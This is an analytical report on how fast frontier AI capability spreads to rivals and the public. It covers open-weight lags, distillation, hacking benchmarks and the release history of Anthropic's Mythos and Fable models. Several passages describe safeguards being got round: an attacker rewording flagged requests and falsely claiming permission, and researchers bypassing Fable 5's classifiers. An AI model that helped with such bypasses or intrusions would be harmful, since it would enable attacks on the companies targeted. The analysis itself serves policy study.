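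For Chinese developers, the main obstacle is chips. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines needed to make them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The paper projects that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. Fast memory is currently the scarcest component. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of this memory, its output that year would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

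Satellite photographs show the same shortage. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the number of cooling units at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much electricity its computers could use, and from that how many chips the site could power. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

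That would still be enough to train a powerful model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's speed at $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If its peak speed is half that in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and it achieves 30 percent of that peak, a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 48 days. That is more computation than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. A run the size of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra would take about 15 months, compared with a month at Colossus 2. The shortage therefore mainly limits other work, because a laboratory with few chips can't run many experiments, serve many customers or operate large numbers of AI agents while a big training run is under way.

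Chinese developers are moving to domestic hardware. DeepSeek runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips and has published the code for doing so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes the company's plans for a cluster of at least 160,000 newer Ascend chips. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so the cluster would roughly match Horinger's present capacity.

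Training a model on such chips is harder than running a finished one, partly because their software is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI found. But training on them at scale may be possible. The Chinese company Meituan has claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Developers in other countries can't count on the same supply, because Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

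The length of the shortage depends partly on US policy. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if China received three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them in foreign data centres. Critics of export controls argue that scarcity forces engineers to find more efficient methods and gives Huawei a guaranteed market. Both effects are real, but they would have to be very large to offset a 25-fold difference in production.

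### Is the know-how for AGI already widespread?

Some people think that rivals will hardly need to take anything from the first developer, because they already have most of the necessary ideas. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so more organisations can afford a given training run each year.
2. AI techniques are usually simple once someone has found them, and knowledge of them spreads quickly.
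3. The range of plausible designs for AGI is already fairly narrow, and many engineers can see most of it.
4. Turning a plausible design into a working system mainly takes experiments, which any moderately creative team can run if it has enough money.
5. So once one group builds AGI, others with similar resources will soon do the same, and eventually almost anyone could.

On this view, theft and distillation speed things up but aren't essential. A system that has to work on one project for months and learn as it goes illustrates the third premise. Engineers already discuss giving such a system a memory it can read and write, having it summarise old material, training it on longer tasks and periodically training it on its own experience. Perhaps nobody outside the leading laboratories knows which combination works, but the list of things to try is public.

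Falling training costs are good evidence for the first premise, although leaders could outbid everyone else for the newest chips. Other developers could also switch a lot of existing hardware to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably not used for it.

The quick copies of AlphaFold 2 and o1 support the second premise, but these are the cases we would expect to hear about. If a laboratory had a method that nobody managed to rediscover, outsiders might not know it existed. The method might also be a thousand small improvements to data and training tasks instead of one simple idea, and rivals couldn't learn all of those from a rumour at a conference.

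The evidence for the third premise is weaker. Some researchers recall that by 2020 or 2021 they could see how language models and reinforcement learning might lead to general systems, and much of what they expected has happened. But people tend to remember the predictions that came true, and a list of plausible ingredients can leave out the one that turns out to matter.

Satisfying the fourth premise takes a lot of compute. MiniMax and Z.ai have talented researchers and access to the same papers as everyone else, yet experiments take up most of their development compute. The first developer might also use its AGI to run experiments faster than anyone else, and so keep extending its lead.

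The argument is therefore fairly convincing for a few rivals with budgets close to the leader's, but much less so for "almost anyone", who would need either to wait decades for hardware to get cheaper or to use a model that somebody else had trained and published.

### If the first AGI is never offered to outsiders

If the developer kept its AGI internal and sold only weaker models, some routes by which rivals could acquire the capability would close, but most would stay at least partly open.

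| Route | What a follower could still do |
|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Run its own experiments, as before |
| Knowing it is possible | Infer it from an announcement, a leak or results that no public model can match |
| Published methods | Use older papers and whatever other laboratories publish |
| Staff who change employer | Hire them, subject to their contracts and to what each of them knows |
| Distillation | Train on weaker public models and on the few AGI outputs that the developer publishes |
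| Theft of weights | Try to steal them |
| Open release | Wait for another developer to catch up and publish its model |

Being unable to distill the AGI would hurt small laboratories most. They could still train on the outputs of the leader's public models, but those outputs wouldn't include what only the AGI can do. A large competitor depends less on distillation, since it can afford its own experiments and may already be testing similar ideas. Keeping the AGI internal could therefore widen the gap between the biggest developers and everyone else without giving the first developer a long lead over its closest rivals.

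Keeping the AGI internal would also make theft more attractive, because a government that could neither rent the system nor learn from its outputs would have no quicker way to get it than stealing it. If the developer also kept the AGI's existence secret, fewer people would try to steal it and rivals would have less reason to rush. But the developer would then have to hide the AGI's results too, and if it couldn't publish or sell them, it would lose much of the reason for building an AGI.

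## How far followers are behind the leader

The waiting times above come from a formula and assumptions about budgets. Researchers can also measure lags directly, by finding the dates on which two models reached the same score. Most researchers compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one, whose developer keeps the weights private. This lag includes the time another developer needs to reach the capability and any delay before it publishes its weights. That delay can be very short. Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on sale on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

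### Looking back and looking ahead

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores. The gap was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. When R1 was released, this lag was 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed model. For o1-preview it was also 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that in September 2024. We usually care more about the forward-looking lag because it determines when everyone will have what only the leader has now. But it depends on models that don't exist yet, so today we can measure only the backward-looking lag.

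If each lag is dated by the closed model's release, averaging only the lags that have ended makes followers seem to be speeding up even if nothing has changed. Suppose a researcher in December looks at the closed models released in September. Any that open models have already matched took three months at most to match, because only three months have passed. Those that take longer to match aren't in the average yet, so the recent average is too low. Dating each lag by the release of the open model that caught up removes this false trend.

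Counting only completed gaps, those where followers have already caught up, doesn't show when a leader has pulled away. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, and this method would have shown no sign of that delay until it was over. One remedy is to compare the best open model with the history of closed models every day, so that the measured lag grows by a day for each day without a better open release.

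### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used the best scores since January 2023 to measure how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot, and for several weeks in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

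For the next estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The rule was lenient, since open models only had to come out ahead in 5 percent of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. Because the method changed between the two estimates, the increase from three months to four is only weak evidence that followers are falling further behind.

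Another approach is to measure, for each test, the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. By this measure, across 17 tests, open models in 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

Other estimates compare individual models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics, science, software and hacking, and found it as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. Ergo's longer lag shows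 that an American company with plenty of chips can trail a Chinese one.

Rivals with budgets similar to the leader's are much closer behind. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, and Meta did so on 8 April. These scores differ by less than their margins of error. In October, Stewart reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. If AGI follows the same pattern, a second large laboratory could have it within weeks or a few months of the first, well before anyone can download it.

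### Lags in hacking skill

Governments measure hacking skill separately, partly because the lag is also the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested them on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, a cyber range where it got only as far as Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the range than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch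 AI's index of hacking skill and found a lag at the upper end of AISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, measures the gap in test results rather than months. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 also tried to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which is to run any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

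K3 looks much closer to the leader when judged by whether it can complete The Last Ones at all. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. The first model to complete it was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). An open-weight developer therefore matched that first success about three months later. K3 was still less reliable than the best closed models, which could by then finish six or seven runs in ten.

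The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness may arise because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a follower that distils Claude would collect few examples of that skill. If this is right, Moonshot soon found another way to acquire it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that, on three new ranges with stronger defences, Moonshot's next model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. This implies a lag of four months to K3.1 Pro's release, or five to the release of its open weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

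The samples were small. On one range, K3.1 Pro finished three of ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the two models could still differ considerably. Neither finished the hardest range. But K3.1 Pro refused no requests, and each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

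| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Test-by-test count, 2026 | 17 tests, public and private | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
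| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking skill | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, three new simulated networks | About 4 months, or 5 to open weights |

### Why the measurements disagree

Developers can train their models for tests they know. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Scores on the public test are also closer to the maximum,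 which narrows the gap between models, but that can't explain why GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.6, a model it had surpassed according to Z.ai's description.

Private tests can have the opposite bias. FrontierMath counts as private, but OpenAI has had access to problems from it, and any advantage from this would make closed models look further ahead than they are.

Followers tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones, as they did in AISI's results. A model that stalls halfway through a simulated attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may have lost track of the plan. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points to the same weakness outside hacking. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 percent. K3 nearly tied with an OpenAI model on command-line tasks but trailed Anthropic's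 Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional work, which means Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of comparisons between the two.

The measured gap depends just as much on the choice of index and reference model. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. By that measure, it was just behind the leader in October. AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which was at the frontier in June but is not Anthropic's most capable model. Government testers also switch off some of the American models' safeguards to find out what the models can do. Ordinary customers can't, so the gap in hacking ability between an open model and the version of a closed model available to the public is smaller than the gap these tests measure.

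Faulty hosting might also account for some of the longer lag on private tests. Testers with private questions often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and use another company's copy of the model, and a faulty installation can lower its scores slightly without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Even then, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. K3 was harder to test because the way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests the institutes could run, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

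A developer may also hold back a skill on purpose. Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). AISI's results show that plenty of ability remained, but the company might have been able to release a stronger model.

The current open-weight lag is probably longer than four months on the work people would most want from AGI, because that work is long and unfamiliar. Six to ten months seems a better estimate.

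### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

METR rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the leader's task length doubles every $d$ months and a follower stays $L$ months behind, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{H_{\text{leader}}}{H_{\text{follower}}} = 2^{L/d}$$

Mozilla fitted METR's data and estimated a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which means the leader can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the follower can. When the leader can handle 12-hour tasks, the follower can handle tasks of about 7 hours, a gap of 5 hours. Eleven months later, if nothing else changes, the leader can handle 48-hour tasks and the follower can handle tasks of about 28 hours. The gap has grown to 20 hours and includes many more kinds of work, even though the lag is still 4.4 months.

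The ratio also grows if the leader speeds up. With a doubling time of 2.75 months, the same lag would leave the leader's task length three times the follower's. Such a speedup could well follow the first AGI if its developer uses it for research. A follower would then have to improve faster just to stay the same number of months behind.

Mozilla's fit also shows open models doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. On a straight-line extrapolation, the lag would disappear in about 11 months. The other general measurements show no such convergence, so relying on this extrapolation would be unwise.

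A single release can also change the gap suddenly. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points on Epoch AI's index. According to Stewart, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, so one update added as many points as the average gap.

### Models the public has not seen

All these measurements start when a closed model comes out or when testers first get access to it. The first AGI may exist for some time before that, and the length of this internal lead is the biggest unknown in the calculation, though dates are available for a few cases.

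The measured lag depends heavily on whether it is counted from the date the leader publishes a model's results or the date it releases the model. OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. In July 2025, Alibaba released an open-weight version of Qwen3 that scored within 1.5 points of o3 on Epoch AI's index, well inside the margin of error. That was 3.3 months after o3's release but 7.1 months after its results were published. GPT-6 Astra was in internal use at least a month before its launch, judging by the dates of its mathematical results.

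Both figures are minimums because staff were using the models before outsiders heard of them. They also come from models that OpenAI chose to announce early, and a developer that said nothing for a year would leave no such announcement to measure from.

A developer that holds back a model can delay public access only until a rival releases something similar. Anthropic let selected outsiders use Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. It later released Opus 4.8 to everyone, but in CAISI's tests that model scored 61 percent on PortBench, well behind Mythos Preview's 80 percent. Anthropic's customers therefore had to wait longer than one product cycle for an equivalent, but they could get something close from OpenAI. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, scored 78 percent on PortBench and beat Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles, though it was much weaker at developing attacks.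 Axios reported that it completed The Last Ones in two runs out of ten, only one fewer than Mythos Preview.

We estimate that the public waits 5 to 14 months for a downloadable equivalent, adding one to four months of internal use to the measured open-weight lag of four to ten months. The gap between laboratories may be shorter, because followers have unreleased models too. If the leader and the follower both test a model for three months before release, the testing does not change the gap between them, but it still adds three months to the public's wait.

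### What the lag implies about budgets

Run backwards, the waiting-time formula turns a lag of $T$ years into a ratio between the leader's budget and the follower's:

$$\frac{C}{B} = g^{T}$$

With $g = 8.5$, a four-month lag implies that the leader spends only about twice as much as the follower. A six-month lag implies about three times as much, and a ten-month lag about six times.

Real differences are larger. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Stewart. If budgets also differed by a factor of seven, the formula would give a lag of 11 months.

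Comparing two models avoids guessing at budgets. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, about an eleventh as many. K2.5 came out 5.7 months later and scored 148 on the index against GPT-5's 150, a difference too small to show which model is better. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the operations needed for a fixed score would fall by a factor of only 2.3 in that time. Moonshot therefore used about a fifth as many operations as the formula predicts.

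Copying and shared knowledge could explain much of this. Epoch AI's estimate of the saving from distillation is about the right size, and published methods and well-travelled engineers would help as well. But other explanations are possible:

- K2.5 may be weaker than its score suggests. If the true lag is closer to the 8 to 10 months found on private tests, less of the difference needs explaining.
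- Algorithms may be improving faster than sixfold a year. At MIRI's high estimate of 60-fold, 5.7 months of progress would account for a factor of seven. But some of that progress may itself reflect copying.
- The leader may have used its compute poorly, or Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, may be too high. Grok 4 took an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 86 times as many as K2.5, and scored slightly lower.

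These explanations have different implications if the leader keeps its AGI secret. A follower can still take advantage of a leader's wastefulness if the leader sells nothing, but it can't distil a model it can't access. If copying accounts for the whole unexplained factor of five, a follower with K2.5's disadvantage and no access to the leader's outputs or unpublished methods would need about 16 months instead of six, even if it still benefited from general algorithmic progress.

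## How developers and governments delay or limit access

How much a follower can copy depends partly on how the leader releases its model. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to vetted partners, sell it to the public or publish the weights, and governments increasingly try to influence that choice. In 2026, AI with a high level of hacking skill went from internal use at one company to free download in a little over eight months, and enough of the dates are public to trace each step.

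### What a developer gains and gives up

If a developer keeps a model internal, rivals can't distil it, criminals can't rent it and all the company's chips stay free for research. But the model earns nothing directly, and investors may want it on sale. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it had just filed confidentially for a public listing, and a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Internal use also has risks. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, its first such review, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

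Managed access brings in some money and lets the developer know who its users are. Knowing the users matters because a security tester and a criminal may type the same request. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. A filter that reads only the request can't tell whether such a claim is true, but someone who vets applicants can at least check it. Vetting takes time, though, and it favours large organisations that the developer already knows.

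Public hosted access earns far more, if the developer has enough chips. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), ordinary subscriptions included the model for only the first two weeks, after which the company planned to charge separately until it had more capacity. A shortage of computing power can therefore limit access even after a developer has decided to release a model. Public access is also open to rivals. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, The Decoder reported. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four weeks in total when K3 came out, so Moonshot would have had to work quickly.

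Legal responsibility is harder to predict. A company that hosts a model has records of what its customers did and could have stopped them, so the victims of an attack have an obvious company to sue. A developer that publishes a model's weights has neither the records nor the control. A court might still hold the developer responsible for foreseeable harm, but the victims would first have to show which model the attacker used.

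Publishing weights also lets competitors sell the model, although the developer may lose less business than expected. Moonshot AI planned to be the only seller of K3.1 Pro for less than two weeks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", which suggests about three trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these would fill the memory of seventy-five 80-gigabyte chips. Most customers will pay someone else to run a model that size, and Moonshot can compete for them, for example by offering a version that is two to three times as fast.

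### From Anthropic's offices to a free download

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. They found that, when told to, it could discover unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write attacks that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.6 on flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

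On 7 April Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that careless releases would help attackers more in the short run, so they wanted defenders to start first. Anthropic's safety policy didn't require the restriction, so a company with the same policy could have sold the model to everyone. The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that about 200 organisations had access by June, including the US government.

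On 9 June Anthropic released a successor under two names, Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the public. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt at distillation, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, so that a user who got slightly past them would still reach nothing dangerous. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, although business customers disliked this.

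Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the safeguards and have Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but outsiders could check them.

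The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|---|
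| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | – | 0 |
| 7 April | Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | 42 | 42 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and vetted partners get Mythos 5 | 63 | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models | 3 | 108 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 19 | 127 |
| 23 October | Moonshot sells hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 114 | 241 |
| 4 November | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights | 12 | 253 |

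Most of the model's abilities, such as programming and financial analysis, reached the public after 105 days, but Anthropic never released the model's hacking skill to the public. That skill stayed under managed access for 199 days, until Moonshot began selling a model that performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's three new test networks.

The evidence that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 rests on few results. On a small corporate network, K3.1 Pro succeeded three times and Mythos 5 twice. Martin reported that K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close but never finished. The two models tied on the third network only because both failed, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already succeeded there. None of the networks had human defenders, who might have noticed the intruder and shut it out.

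The tests also leave out much of what had worried Anthropic. According to NIST, the US standards agency, simulated networks of this kind start with the attacker already having some access. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can find a new flaw in a browser and write an attack for it. K3 failed the browser tasks in July. K3.1 Pro may do much better, but its results on the simulated networks don't show whether it would.

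### How unusual Mythos was

If Mythos was far ahead of the trend, its path to open weights may be a poor guide to how fast an ordinary new capability would spread. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pools about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. At the usual rate of progress, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027.

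Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and caused no catastrophe. Part of the disagreement arose because some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. Other tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models.

The sceptics have a stronger case about finding flaws than about exploiting them. Glasswing partners reported far more flaws than usual, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

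A developer gains more time by withholding a model that is seven months ahead than one that a rival will match next month. But even a seven-month lead gave defenders a head start of less than seven months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public only 16 days after Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 could do some of the same hacking.

### OpenAI's tiers and a request from the White House

OpenAI also sorts users by how much it trusts them. It launched a vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and by May it offered GPT-5.5 in three versions (Machine Herald, 2026). The public version had standard restrictions, the second had looser filters for defensive work, and the highest tier was a restricted preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

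OpenAI limited access to its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In late June, two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked it to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Around 20 organisations got access on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

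OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It described the preview as the quickest route to a wide release. It also said that the top model, Sol, had found flaws in two browsers' code but had not built a complete working attack on its own.

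Government experts tested the model further, and OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. When news reports said the government had approved the release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That may be legally correct, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

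Managed access began as a temporary measure for one alarming model and has become a regular product. Both companies kept restricted versions after the summer. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic later let security teams also apply to use advanced hacking abilities on its cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

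### What governments can do

The US government's general approach is voluntary. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, an executive order of 2 June gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which results make a system a "covered frontier model". Fortune (2026) reported that developers may give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. If government testers work alongside the developer's own, the 30 days may not delay public access.

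Export controls are much blunter. The June order took effect immediately, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the motive was national security or hostility to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

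Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A law requiring approval before release would give developers clearer rules and a way to appeal. Regulators would have to decide how much danger to accept. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly every new model, because all safeguards have some weakness. The law would not limit a developer's internal use of a model unless it covered that separately.

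All these powers work best on hosted models. A single letter cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide within hours, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded the model. To restrict open weights, a government has to act before publication and have authority over the publisher. The US government could forbid Amazon or Meta to publish a model, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to stop Moonshot. It could tell American hosting companies not to offer Chinese models, but this would mainly inconvenience law-abiding customers, since criminals could use a foreign host.

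Uren concluded in June that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing computer systems. He expects that anyone will eventually be able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. K3.1 Pro needs dozens of data-centre chips, but attacks with it are cheap enough that criminals could rent the hardware.

Governments can also try to keep a discovery from being made. In December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin writes that the National Security Agency had reportedly been urging developers to limit this kind of work because the developers had disclosed findings that weaken some encryption now in use. A working method for breaking a cipher could spread as a short document, so restricting access to the model would not be enough. But the block applies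 only to Claude, so anyone with a capable open-weight model can continue this work, as can any foreign government with its own AI researchers.

### Can one permissive developer undo everyone else's restraint?

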